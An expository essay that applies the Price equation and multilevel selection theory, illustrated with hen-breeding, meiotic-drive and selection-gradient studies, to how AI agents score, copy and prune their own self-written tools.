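# What an agent's selection among its own tools, rules and skills actually favours

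## How an agent selects among its own parts, and how to measure what is selected

Some computer programs write parts of themselves while they run. A language-model agent, a program in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with software, may write a short function for reading invoices, save it, and call it again a week later. Some learning programs of the 1980s also wrote if-then rules for their own use. A *component* is any part that an agent makes for itself and can later keep, copy, change or discard, whether it is a rule, tool, skill, subprogram or stored note. The *agent* is the whole system, whose performance the designer cares about.

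An agent that keeps writing components eventually has more than it can store or search, so it needs a way to rank them and drop the poor ones. *Internal selection* is the keeping, copying and discarding of components inside one agent. The same algebra describes internal selection and natural selection. Biologists use an identity called the Price equation to calculate how the average of any trait changes when some members of a population leave more copies than others. The equation also applies to populations of non-living things, such as an agent's components.

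### The make-score-prune loop

Internal selection runs in rounds. The agent makes a component, either from scratch or by altering one it already has. It then works on tasks with its stock of components and gives each component a numerical *score*. The score might be the number of times the agent called the component, the share of tasks that succeeded when it was used, or the grade a language model gave its code. The agent then applies a pruning rule to the scores, keeping some components unchanged, duplicating or rewriting others into new versions, and deleting the rest. The survivors form the stock for the next round. The agent may also use them as examples when it writes new components, so one round of selection can influence components written later.

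The designer sets up the loop and may then leave it alone for thousands of rounds. That is much of its appeal, but it also means that nobody may be watching when the components the pruning rule favours stop being the ones that help.

### Goal, score, fitness and contribution

Four quantities are easy to confuse. The *designer's goal* is what the agent is meant to achieve, such as solving as many tasks as possible. The *score* is the number the agent uses to rank its components. *Fitness*, written w, is how many copies of a component exist after a round of selection, counting the original if the agent keeps it. *Contribution*, written g, is how much better the agent does at the designer's goal with the component than without it.

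An agent might have four tools and score each one by the number of calls it made to that tool over the last 100 tasks. Its pruning rule is to duplicate the tool with the most calls, delete the tool with the fewest, and keep the other two.

| Tool | Contribution (extra tasks solved per 100) | Calls (the score) | Fitness (copies left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 60 | 2 |
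| D | −4 | 35 | 1 |
| Mean | 2 | 30 | 1 |

B might handle a rare kind of problem that nothing else in the library can, so that five calls yield four extra solutions. C might tidy text that was already tidy. D might look facts up in an outdated table, so the agent would solve four more tasks in every hundred if it had never written D.

Fitness in this sense does not imply usefulness, since C has the highest fitness of the four and does nothing for the designer. A part's score can also differ from its fitness, because a limit on the size of the library, a rule for breaking ties and chance in deletion all change how many copies a part with a given score gets.

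Contribution is the hardest of the four to observe. Measuring it for D means running the agent on a batch of tasks with D, running it again on the same batch without D, and taking the difference. Counting the successes in which D took part measures something else, because the agent might have had most of those successes without D. Dividing responsibility for the success or failure of the whole among its components is the problem of *credit assignment*. Testing every tool this way takes one batch with all the tools and another for each tool removed. That is practical for four tools, which need five batches, but four hundred tools need 401, and the agent falls back on a simpler measure, such as counting calls.

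After one round of pruning, the library holds A, two copies of C, and D. The agent followed its rule exactly and discarded its second-best tool. Mean contribution has fallen from 2 to (8 + 0 + 0 − 4)/4 = 1. Mean calls, the score the agent selects on, have risen from 30 to (20 + 60 + 60 + 35)/4 = 43.75, if each copy has the call count of its original.

### The Price equation

The Price equation expresses such changes in terms of *covariance*, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. Covariance is the average, across all tools, of each tool's difference from the mean in one quantity multiplied by its difference from the mean in the other. It is positive when tools above average in one quantity tend to be above average in the other, and negative when they tend to be below.

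For fitness and contribution, A and D add nothing to the sum because each left one copy, which is the average. B left one copy fewer than average and contributed 2 more than average, so its product is −2. C left one copy more than average and contributed 2 less, so its product is also −2. The total is −4, and the average over the four tools is −1. Mean contribution also fell by 1, and the derivation shows why the two numbers have to agree.

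Suppose there are n components. Component i has some measurable property, its *trait* z_i, and leaves w_i copies. The copies may differ from the original, so let their average trait be z_i + Δz_i. Before the round, the mean trait is the sum of z_i divided by n. After the round there are n × mean w components in all, and each original counts once for every copy it left:

new mean z = Σ w_i (z_i + Δz_i) / (n × mean w)

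Writing E for the average over the n originals and splitting the sum in two gives

new mean z = E(wz)/mean w + E(w × Δz)/mean w

Multiplying out the definition of covariance gives Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − mean w × mean z. So E(wz)/mean w equals mean z plus Cov(w, z)/mean w. Substituting this and subtracting the old mean from both sides leaves the Price equation:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/mean w + E(w × Δz)/mean w

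The part with the covariance is the *selection term*, the change due to components with some trait values leaving more copies. The other part is the *transmission term*, the change due to copies differing from their originals. The equation holds for any trait and any pruning rule because its derivation uses only the definitions of a mean and a covariance. With calls as the trait, the selection term is +13.75, which is the whole rise from 30 to 43.75.

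Dividing by mean w corrects for growth. Suppose an agent doubled its library by leaving 2, 0, 4 and 2 copies. The covariance between fitness and contribution would be −2 and mean w would be 2, so mean contribution would again fall by 1.

The algebra comes from *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970), a note in *Nature*. George Price was writing about changes in gene frequency, but he pointed out that the result applied outside genetics and gave the example of a university course. If a student's chance of finishing depends on IQ and the course doesn't change IQs, the covariance term alone gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who finish. If the course does change IQs, the transmission term is also needed. Price noted that group selection called for more elaborate mathematics, and he took up that subject in a 1972 paper.

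Price acknowledged that recognising the covariance doesn't help with numerical work, but he thought it useful for reasoning. He recommended picturing a graph of each individual's number of offspring against the trait, with a straight line fitted to the points. The covariance equals the slope of that line times the variance of the trait, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Anyone who proposes a reason why selection favoured a trait can then ask whether it would have made the slope differ from zero. For the four tools, the variance of contribution is 20 and the slope is −0.05 copies per extra task solved, so the covariance is again −1. Selection can therefore fail to improve contribution for two unrelated reasons. The slope may be zero or negative, which is a fault in the score, or the tools may differ so little in contribution that even a perfect score could barely improve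 it.

### When copies differ from their originals

So far each copy has matched its original, but a language-model agent often rewrites a tool when saving it again, which may make the tool better or worse. Suppose the agent revises both copies of C so that each now adds one solved task per 100, and leaves A and D alone. The four surviving copies then gain 2 in total, an average of 0.5 each, so the transmission term is +0.5. Mean contribution changes by −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and ends at 1.5. A designer who looked only at the mean would see a mild decline and miss that selection lowered the mean by 1 and rewriting recovered half of that loss.

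Because this term is weighted by w, a brilliant revision of B would have added nothing to it if the agent had then deleted B. Copies can also change without anyone editing their code. Two identical copies of C would probably split the 60 calls that C used to get, leaving each with 30. The transmission term for calls would then be −15, and mean calls would drop to 28.75, although selection alone would have raised them by 13.75.

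This form of the equation leaves out components that the agent writes from scratch, because they have no originals. They have to be counted separately, because they can hide losses from selection. If the agent finishes the first version of the round, with unaltered copies, by writing a new tool that contributes 6, the library has five tools with a mean contribution of (8 + 0 + 0 − 4 + 6)/5 = 2, the same as at the start of the round. The new tool has offset the loss from selection, and the agent will have to keep writing new tools to do so every round.

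### The same equation in learning algorithms

The equation applies well beyond libraries of tools. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives from it a common form for the update step of most learning methods, in which the change in a system's parameters equals Mf + b, plus noise. The force f is the slope of performance against each parameter. The metric M rescales the step, and in a population it is the table of variances and covariances among the parameters. The bias b is the equation's transmission term and covers changes to the parameter values themselves. Natural selection, Bayesian updating, Newton's method and the gradient methods that train neural networks all fit this form but differ in how they obtain M, f and b. Frank presents the law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis.

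Internal selection is at one end of the range of methods that Frank describes. Newton's method calculates its slopes at a single set of parameters, whereas a population method gets them by comparing many variants that exist side by side. An agent's tool library is a population of this kind, and each tool's traits come bundled together. The agent therefore has to select whole tools and cannot combine A's contribution with C's call count.

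Frank also states when fitness matches what an algorithm is supposed to improve. If the performance function accounts for every force on the frequencies of the variants, fitness is performance rescaled so that its mean is 1. If some further constraint also acts, frequencies no longer move in the best direction for performance, and fitness differs from performance. The Price equation still holds, since w is always based on the copies that variants actually left, but an increase in something correlated with w is then no evidence of a rise in performance. For the four tools, fitness and performance differ widely from the start, because the pruning rule never used the designer's performance function.

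### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The covariance between fitness and contribution was −1, yet the pruning rule does not refer to contribution. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, introduced a distinction in 1984 that fits this case. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) says there is selection *for* a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. There is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason.

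Sober's illustration was a child's toy, which *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes as a closed container with stacked platforms whose holes get narrower towards the bottom. The toy holds balls of several sizes, and the smallest happen to be green. When the toy is shaken, only green balls reach the bottom. This is selection of green balls but selection for small size, because a large green ball would have stuck and a small red one would have dropped through.

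In the four-tool library, there is selection for being called often. The loss of contribution is a by-product, like the green colour, and occurs because the tools the agent calls most happen to be the less useful ones. C's uselessness spread because C was called often. This is *hitchhiking*, the spread of a trait or component because it occurs together with a favoured one.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that evolutionary theory could justify the distinction. He argued that when two traits always occur together, selection can be for one of them only if a mind chooses between them or there is a law about which does better, and nature has neither. Sober replied that selection for a trait is a matter of cause and effect, and that causal facts are facts like any others. He added that Fodor had conceded that the toy's mechanism determines what it selects for. Agents are closer to the toy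 than to nature, because a designer can read the pruning rule and see which properties it takes as input. This is harder to do when a language model grades the components, because the code doesn't show the model's reasons for a grade.

Luque has a different complaint, that the toy makes selection look like a filter. He imagines ten healthy birds on an island with plenty of food, where one pair digests food twice as fast as the others and so has more time to breed. Every bird leaves offspring and none are removed, but fast digestion still spreads. In his simplified version, each blue ball adds two copies per generation and each red ball adds one. By the sixth generation, one blue ball has become 243 and one red ball has become 32, with none removed.

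The point also applies to agents that never delete anything. Suppose the four-tool agent had kept all its originals and added the copies, so that the tools ended the round with 2, 1, 3 and 2 copies. The covariance is still −1, but mean fitness is now 2, so mean contribution falls from 2 to 1.5, half as much as it fell with deletion.

### Separating a trait's own effect from hitchhiking

When nobody can read the mechanism, statistics can partly substitute. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) is the source of the standard method, *partial regression*. It models fitness as a function of several traits at once instead of just one, so each coefficient estimates how much fitness changes with one trait while the others stay fixed. Biologists call these coefficients selection gradients. They split each trait's total covariance with fitness into a part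 from the trait itself and parts from the traits it is correlated with.

*Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) works through Lande and Arnold's own data, from 94 bugs that washed up on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the bugs as a whole, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, even though selection strongly favoured larger ones. The gradient for thorax size was 0.58, meaning that between two bugs alike in head, wing and scutellum (a plate on the back), the one with the larger thorax was more likely to live. But bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings, with a correlation of 0.71, and selection against large wings was even stronger, with a gradient of −0.74. Multiplying these two figures gives −0.53, which cancels nearly all of the advantage of a large thorax, and small contributions from the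 other traits make the total slightly negative.

A trait can also spread because it is correlated with a selected trait, even if it has no detectable effect of its own. During a drought in 1977, most of the ground finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major died, and the survivors were larger in every measured trait, including beak length. According to CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, the gradients showed selection for heavier birds and deeper beaks, but no sign of selection on beak length. The gradients alone could not rule out an unmeasured trait as the cause, but researchers also had independent evidence that birds with deeper beaks could crack the large seeds that remained.

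For the four tools the calculation needs two more numbers, the variance of calls, 412.5, and the covariance of contribution with calls, −50. The partial regression coefficients come out at about +0.048 copies per unit of contribution and +0.039 copies per call. The covariance of −1 then divides as follows:

Cov(w, g) = 0.048 × 20 + 0.039 × (−50) ≈ 0.96 − 1.96 = −1

As with the bugs, the sign changes when calls are held fixed. The slope for contribution goes from −0.05 on its own to slightly positive, so the whole decline comes from contribution's correlation with calls.

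However, the pruning rule uses only calls, so the true effect of contribution on copies, at a given number of calls, is zero. The regression finds a small positive effect of 0.048 because A and D each left one copy, although the agent called D 35 times and A only 20. A straight line that rises with calls cannot give both tools the same number of copies, so the regression attributes the difference to A's higher contribution. This can easily happen with only four data points. Software allows a better check than any regression, because an experimenter can edit a tool's recorded contribution, leave its calls unchanged, rerun the pruning step and see whether the number of copies changes.

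A deeper difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed when measuring selection. Morrissey (2014), in *Selection and evolution of causally-covarying traits*, observes that biologists usually read selection gradients as measures of "selection for", although a gradient captures only a trait's direct effect. In his data on 1,284 female Soay lambs, heavier newborns were more likely to survive their first winter because they grew into heavier lambs by August, and August weight strongly affected survival. Birth weight had little direct effect, so a regression that includes August weight makes it look nearly irrelevant. Morrissey therefore proposes an extended gradient, which adds up a trait's effects along every causal path to fitness, and argues that it comes closer to what Sober meant by "selection for".

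The same choice between explanations arises with tools, and it changes the conclusion. Perhaps A and B get few calls because one call solves the problem, while the agent calls D repeatedly without success. Low call counts would then be an effect of high contribution. If this explains the whole association, each extra unit of contribution reduces the number of calls by 2.5, and its total effect on fitness is 0.048 − 2.5 × 0.039 = −0.05, which is the slope from the simple regression. In that case the pruning rule does select against usefulness, and it will continue to do so with tools the agent has yet to write. If the association is a coincidence of these four tools, the loss is hitchhiking and may not recur. Both explanations fit the table equally well, so telling them apart requires examining why the agent calls each tool.

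### The test

To check whether internal selection is helping, a designer can take contribution as the trait and compute the two terms of the Price equation. A negative covariance between fitness and contribution means that the agent is losing its useful parts, even if the scores look good. A covariance near zero means that selection is doing nothing for the goal, even if components are replaced quickly. To judge the size of the covariance, the designer can compare it with the best value the same pruning rule could have produced. In the four-tool example, the covariance would have been +3 if the agent had ranked the tools by contribution and again left 2, 1, 1 and 0 copies in order of rank, and −3 if it had ranked them in reverse. Scoring by calls gave −1, which is worse than the average of zero expected from choosing at random.

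The transmission term has to be read separately because it can outweigh selection in either direction, and because it reflects changes in the other components around a component as well as in its own code. For example, the ideal ranking leaves the agent with two copies of A. If they are identical, the agent can lose either one without solving fewer tasks, so each copy contributes zero, where the original contributed 8. That makes the transmission term −4, and mean contribution falls by 1, as it did under the score by calls. But if the tools otherwise work independently, the agent now solves four more tasks per 100 because it has lost only D, whereas under the score by calls it lost B and solves four fewer. Mean contribution therefore can't substitute for the performance of the whole agent, and a designer has to measure both.

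## Caged hens and cheating genes: selection within and between groups

Poultry breeders have to deal with hens that lay many eggs but lower the output of their cage. Commercial laying hens live several to a cage, where they peck one another, sometimes to death. A hen may lay many eggs partly because she keeps her cage-mates away from the food, in which case her own egg count overstates what she adds to the cage's total.

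### Breeding from whole cages

William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, scored whole cages of hens instead of individual birds. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes the experiment, which began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed the hens fathered by each cock together in a shared cage, and kept or rejected each family as a whole when he chose parents for the next generation. He also maintained an unselected control line, with about as many breeders, in one-bird cages. Annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. The hens also laid more eggs, while egg weight stayed the same.

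| Selected line, in shared cages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Multiplying days survived by the laying rate gives about 88 eggs before and 237 after, close to the recorded totals. Survival roughly doubled while the laying rate rose by less than a third, so most of the extra eggs came from hens that would otherwise have died. Most of the change in survival had occurred by the third generation.

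Mortality in the control line was 9.1%, so by the end the selected hens died no more often in shared cages than unselected hens did alone. But because the control hens lived alone, these figures can't fully separate genetic change from any change in the shared cages over the years. A later comparison addressed this problem and also tested breeding from the best individual layers. The company that supplied the original birds had continued to breed them for output in single-bird cages (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014, *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*). Twenty years after taking the first sample, the researchers took a second and housed all three lines both singly and in cages of twelve, with untrimmed beaks and full light.

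In single cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs, followed by the group-selected hens and then the controls. In cages of twelve, the group-selected hens laid the most. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of the commercial hens in those cages had died, compared with 54% of the controls and 20% of the group-selected hens. Two decades of selecting the best individual layers had apparently made the commercial hens more dangerous to one another.

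The company scored hens in single cages, where a hen can't gain anything by bullying, so the score contained no information about her effect on others. Bruce Griffing, a geneticist, had worked out in theory how selection on such a score could go wrong. He separated a gene's direct effect, on the animal that carries it, from its associative effect, on each of that animal's companions. In a group of n animals, the gene changes the group's output by the direct effect plus n − 1 times the associative effect. A gene that adds ten eggs to its carrier's total and takes one from each of eleven cage-mates lowers the cage's output by one egg. If genes with good direct effects tend to have bad associative effects, selection on individual performance will spread the harm along with the benefit, which is a case of hitchhiking.

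The biologist David Sloan Wilson gives a different version of the experiment in his introduction to an interview with Muir, Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016). He writes that Muir bred from the most productive hen in each nine-hen cage and got birds so aggressive that six of the nine were dead. In that version, hens win by suppressing their neighbours, so the score directly rewards harm. In the comparison that Muir and colleagues published, individual selection took place in single cages, where the score did not reflect harm to other hens. Muir explains in the same interview that the breeders used single cages because nobody could tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg. This solved the credit-assignment problem, but it also removed the conditions in which the hens would live.

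Breeders can also keep scoring birds individually and change which birds live together. Muir and colleagues describe an experiment that selected two lines of Japanese quail for individual body weight in the same way, in cages of sixteen. Cage-mates were half-siblings in one line and a random mixture in the other. The random line made no significant progress, while the response in the family line was an order of magnitude greater. Mortality was 8.5% in the random cages and 6.6% in the family cages. In a family cage, a bird with genes for harming its companions tends to have companions with the same genes, so its own weight reflects part of the damage those genes cause.

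Species other than hens and quail show the same effect. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* cites experiments in which selection among whole groups changed the population size of flour beetles and the leaf area of the plant *Arabidopsis*, although selection among individuals changed neither. The beetle groups were random mixtures, so relatedness among group members helps but isn't always necessary.

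### The Price equation for groups

Applying the Price equation twice extends it to groups. Suppose the groups are of equal size. Treat each group as if it were one individual, whose trait Z is the mean trait of its members and whose fitness W is the mean number of copies they leave. Then

change in mean z = Cov(W, Z)/mean w + E(W × ΔZ)/mean w

ΔZ is the change in the mean trait inside a group, and the ordinary equation describes that change too. Within any one group,

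W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

where the covariance and the average now cover only that group's members. Substituting this into the first line gives the multilevel form:

change in mean z = Cov(W, Z)/mean w + E[Cov(w, z)]/mean w + E(w × Δz)/mean w

Cov(W, Z)/mean w measures selection between groups, E[Cov(w, z)]/mean w measures selection within them, and the transmission term is the same as before. *Multilevel selection* is selection acting at both levels at once.

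For example, suppose two agents each have four components. Some components are cooperative, meaning they help the others in the same agent, and the rest are selfish.

| | First agent | Second agent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative components | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Selfish components | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Copies left by each cooperative component | 4 | 1 | |
| Copies left by each selfish component | 5 | 2 | |
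| Components after the round | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Cooperative share before | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cooperative share after | 0.706 | 0.143 | 0.542 |

Selfish components leave one more copy than cooperative ones in both agents, so the cooperative share falls within each agent. But it rises across the two agents combined, because the agent with more cooperative components grows faster.

To apply the equation, let z be 1 for a cooperative component and 0 for a selfish one. Mean fitness is 4.25 in the first agent, 1.75 in the second and 3 overall. The covariance between the agents' fitness and their cooperative shares is 1.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125, and dividing by 3 gives a between-group term of +0.104. Within each agent, the covariance between fitness and z is −0.1875, and dividing by 3 gives a within-group term of −0.0625. The sum is +0.042, which is the rise in the overall cooperative share from 0.5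 to 0.542.

This rise doesn't last if the two agents continue with the same copy numbers in every round. The overall share reaches 0.570 after the second round, then falls to 0.564 after the third and 0.488 after the fifth. By then nearly all the components belong to the first agent, so selection between groups has little difference left to act on, while selfish components are still gaining inside that agent. Between-group selection needs a fresh supply of groups that differ. Muir supplied one by rejecting whole families and forming new cages every generation.

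With only one agent, the between-group term is zero, because a single pair of values for W and Z has no covariance. The first agent on its own would go from a cooperative share of 0.75 to 0.706. If selfish components continued to leave five copies for every four left by cooperative ones, the share would be about 0.24 after ten rounds and 0.03 after twenty. This calculation does not include how well the agent does its work. In a single agent, the score is the only way the goal can affect which components spread.

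Running many agents and copying the best ones would bring the between-group term back, but its strength would depend on how the groups are set up. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, group selection works best when groups are small, their members are closely related, migrants are rare and no survivors of a failed group join new ones. These conditions are uncommon in nature, so many biologists doubt that group selection has produced much cooperation there. A breeder or someone managing a collection of software agents can impose them.

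For group selection to curb harmful behaviour, the damage also has to fall on the group that causes it. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth, 2026) simulated consumers who harvest a renewable resource and either restrain themselves or take all they can. When each neighbourhood had its own stock, group selection for restraint outweighed individual selection against it. When everyone drew on one global stock, selection at both levels favoured unrestrained harvesting, and the resource and the population always collapsed. Agents that shared a computing budget might be in a similar position, since an agent full of wasteful components would slow its competitors as much as itself.

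### The t haplotype

Genes inside one organism also compete to leave copies. A mouse has two versions of most chromosomes, one from each parent, and normally passes each version to half of its offspring. A *meiotic driver* is a stretch of DNA that reaches more than half of the offspring.

The best-known example is the *t haplotype* of house mice, a block of genes that takes up about a third of chromosome 17. Several inversions, which are stretches of reversed DNA, prevent it from exchanging pieces with the ordinary version, so mice inherit it whole. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a male with one copy passes it to 90–100% of his offspring. Females with one copy pass it to the usual half, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, which also puts the haplotype's age at 1.5 to 2 million years.

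The male produces equal numbers of sperm with and without t. Genes in the block make products that probably reach both kinds and upset a protein that controls the beating of the sperm's tail. Sperm with t also contain a version of this protein that doesn't respond to the disturbance. This version stays inside the cells that made it, so sperm without t are unprotected, swim badly and rarely fertilise an egg.

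Mice that inherit two copies of t die before birth or are sterile, depending on the variant. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found that, for a lethal variant, litters were 40% smaller when each parent carried one copy, with about four pups instead of seven. Drive accounts for much of this loss. The mother passes t to half of her embryos and the father to nearly all, so almost half of the embryos get two copies, compared with a quarter under fair inheritance.

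If the mouse is the group and its two versions of the chromosome are the members, within-group selection in males strongly favours t and between-group selection opposes it. A simple model shows where the two should balance. Suppose a share H of adults carry one copy, males pass it to a fraction m of their offspring, females pass it to half, and embryos with two copies die. Among the embryos, H(m + ½ − mH) have one copy and mH²/2 have two. The share of carriers among the survivors stays constant when

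H = 1 − √(1/m − 1)

With m at 0.9, two thirds of adult mice should carry t, and with m at 0.95, 77% should. Presgraves and colleagues note that the share in real populations ranges from zero to about 30%, so something else must be keeping t rarer than this. One reason may be that females mate with several males, since a male with half his sperm disabled is likely to do badly when they compete with another male's.

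### The parliament of genes

If genes can spread at the organism's expense, it is puzzling that organisms work as well as they do. In the 1970s the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed an answer, which he called the *parliament of genes*. A driver harms the organism, so nearly all the other genes leave fewer copies. A mutation in one of them that suppresses the driver can therefore spread, and such a mutation is likely because they far outnumber the driver.

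Scott and West (2019) modelled this in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. A gene distorts a trait of the organism away from its best value and so passes to a fraction (1 + a)/2 of the organism's offspring, where a is the transmission advantage. The distortion also reduces the number of offspring from 1 to 1 − c. The distorter spreads if c < a(1 − c), meaning it gains more offspring through biased transmission than it loses through harm to the organism. A suppressor that reduces the number of offspring by a fraction s then spreads if s < c, meaning the suppressor reduces offspring less than the distortion it prevents.

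Weak distorters therefore escape suppression but do little damage, while strong ones bring about their own removal. In one of Scott and West's worked cases, suppression reduces the number of offspring by 15%. With the curves they chose for a and c, a distorter can then escape only if it reaches fewer than about 63% of its carrier's offspring. Selection among distorters also tends to favour stronger ones, until extra transmission no longer makes up for lost offspring, and this can carry them over that threshold. In simulations where distorters and suppressors could arise across the whole genome, the majority generally prevailed, whatever the genome size or mutation rate.

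One example from Presgraves and colleagues fits the theory closely. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, an X-chromosome gene called *Dox* disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so that more than 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. Biologists rarely see this happen, because a modified copy of *Dox* on another chromosome silences the original and restores an equal sex ratio.

Scott and West's result does not directly cover the t haplotype, because they set aside drivers that win by disabling rival sperm, reasoning that these gain nothing from altering the organism's traits. Other evidence, however, shows that suppressors can evolve against drivers of this type. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, studied a sperm-killing driver in another fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. Without suppression it reached all of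 a male's offspring, yet its frequency in wild populations is below 10%. The researchers found suppressors in 52 of 90 strains from one natural population. Males carrying the driver had about 225 offspring with one particular suppressor and about 104 without it, so the suppressor is a net benefit wherever the driver is present.

It is less clear that the driver made these suppressors common, since they are also common in some populations without it, such as one in Texas. Suppression also does not always succeed. *Ancient gene drives* describes drivers that have persisted without taking over, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of years.

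The parliament of genes works because almost all genes spread through the organism's offspring, so they all leave fewer copies when the organism does badly. Components of a single agent have no such shared route. If a selfish tool wastes the agent's time, the other tools leave fewer copies only if the score registers the waste, and a component that blocked the selfish tool would spread only if the score credited it for doing so. A designer who wants the equivalent of a parliament has to build the common interest into the scoring.

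### Contextual analysis

Biologists disagree about how to divide a change between levels. The main rival to Price's division is *contextual analysis*, which Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth proposed in 1987. It uses the partial regression that Lande and Arnold applied to correlated traits, but predicts fitness from a component's own trait z and its group's mean trait Z. The individual part of the change is the coefficient of z times the variance of z, divided by mean w. The group part is the coefficient of Z times the variance of Z, also divided by mean w.

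For the two agents, the equation w = 0.5 − z + 6Z reproduces all four copy numbers exactly. In either agent, a cooperative component gets one fewer copy than an uncooperative one, and components of both kinds get three more copies in the first agent than in the second. The individual part is −1 × 0.25/3 = −0.083 and the group part is 6 × 0.0625/3 = +0.125. The total is +0.042, the same as with Price's method, but Price's parts were −0.0625 and +0.104. The parts differ because cooperative components lose a copy in both agents, and the first agent has more of them. Price's method subtracts that extra loss from the first agent's performance, whereas contextual analysis counts it in the individual part.

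If one cooperative component in the first agent turned selfish, the agent's cooperative share would drop to 0.5 and, by the fitted equation, the component would leave 3.5 copies instead of 4. Cooperating therefore increases the number of copies a component leaves, but reduces that number relative to its neighbours'. Krupp (2024) points out in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* that writers on multilevel selection may call such behaviour altruistic because of the relative loss, while in kin selection theory altruism requires a net cost over a lifetime.

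The two methods disagree more seriously when the group has no effect. Suppose good components leave 4 copies each and poor ones leave 2, whichever agent they are in. The first agent has three good components and the second has one. The share of good components then rises from 0.5 to 0.667.

| Method | Group part | Individual part |
|---|---|---|
| Price's division | +0.042 | +0.125 |
| Contextual analysis | 0 | +0.167 |

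Price's method attributes a quarter of the rise to selection between agents, although neither agent did anything for its components and the first only started with more good ones. Contextual analysis gives the sensible answer here because the agent's average adds nothing after accounting for a component's own quality.

Contextual analysis can also go wrong in other situations. Krupp takes two examples from the philosopher Samir Okasha, in which the groups are organisms and the members are two versions of a gene, A and B. In one, every organism has the same number of offspring because resources are fixed, but A gets more than its fair share when paired with B. Under contextual analysis, this counts as selection between organisms because A's success depends on its partner, even though no organism outperforms another. The biologist Charles Goodnight accepts that result and argues that selection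 between organisms exactly cancels the effect of selection within them. Krupp replies that the fixed supply of resources already explains why the organisms do equally well. The same ambiguity would arise in agents whose libraries have a fixed number of slots, where a tool's survival depends on its competitors but every library ends the round the same size.

In the other example, the organisms do differ in fitness. It is 16 for those with two copies of A, 12 for those with one of each, and 8 for those with two copies of B. Each A leaves 8 copies and each B leaves 4, whichever partner it has, because A's advantage over B inside a mixed organism exactly offsets that organism's lower output. Contextual analysis therefore finds no selection between organisms.

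Okasha and Krupp conclude that no statistical method gives the right division in every case, because the right method depends on which level the trait affects directly. This causal question is easier to answer for software than for animals, since an experimenter can move a component from one agent to another, leave everything else unchanged and count the component's copies.

### Two meanings of group fitness

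Even when biologists agree on the causes, they may mean different things by "group fitness". Heisler and Damuth identified two meanings, and Okasha built on the distinction. In *multilevel selection 1*, a group's fitness is the average number of new individuals its members produce, and the aim is to explain which kinds of individual become common. In *multilevel selection 2*, a group's fitness is the number of new groups it founds, and the aim is to explain which kinds of group become common.

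The calculation for the two agents was of the first kind, since W was the mean number of copies per component. For the second kind, someone would have to copy whole agents. If a designer started three new agents from the first agent's library and shut down the second agent, the first would have a fitness of 3 and the second a fitness of 0, however many components each had accumulated. An agent whose library grows from four tools to forty has high fitness in the first sense but zero in the second if nobody starts another agent from it. Muir's breeding programme is of the first kind if one counts the chicks from each chosen family, and of the second kind if one counts the new family cages those chicks fill.

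The multilevel Price equation covers only the first kind, because it defines W as an average over members. For the second kind, we can use the ordinary Price equation and treat whole agents as the individuals. The trait can then be one that no component has by itself, such as the share of tasks the agent solves.

### Can an identity explain anything?

Matthijs van Veelen, an economist who works on evolutionary theory, rejects much of what biologists do with the Price equation. He objects that the equation is an identity, so it predicts and explains nothing. It is true of any list of parents and copies, so no observation could contradict it, and we know its terms only after counting the copies.

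The t haplotype illustrates the objection well. The model of drive and lethality predicted that at least two thirds of mice should carry t. The prediction was wrong, which showed that at least one of the model's assumptions was false. The Price equation, applied to the same mice, would have balanced whatever share of them carried t.

Defenders of the equation tend to concede part of this. Steven Frank, whom Krupp quotes, wrote in 1998 that partitions are "simply notational conventions and tools of reasoning". Even the line between selection and transmission depends on a convention, because fitness appears in both terms. Krupp gives an alternative form, Cov(w, z′)/mean w + E(Δz), where z′ is the mean trait of a component's copies. When the agent with tools A to D rewrote both copies of C, mean contribution fell by 0.5. The usual form divides this into −1 for selection and +0.5 for transmission.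 The alternative form gives −0.75 and +0.25 if B, which left no copies, counts as unchanged. Anyone comparing selection terms across agents therefore has to use the same form for all of them.

Van Veelen restated his case in 2020, when Andy Gardner and, separately, Okasha and Jun Otsuka also published papers on the equation. Mann's *The Price Equation Since Price* (2025) treats the discussion as unfinished. Krupp, citing Okasha and Otsuka, argues that the covariance shows only selection *of* a trait, in Sober's sense, unless causal assumptions accompany it. On this view the equation can contribute to an explanation, but it doesn't supply those assumptions.

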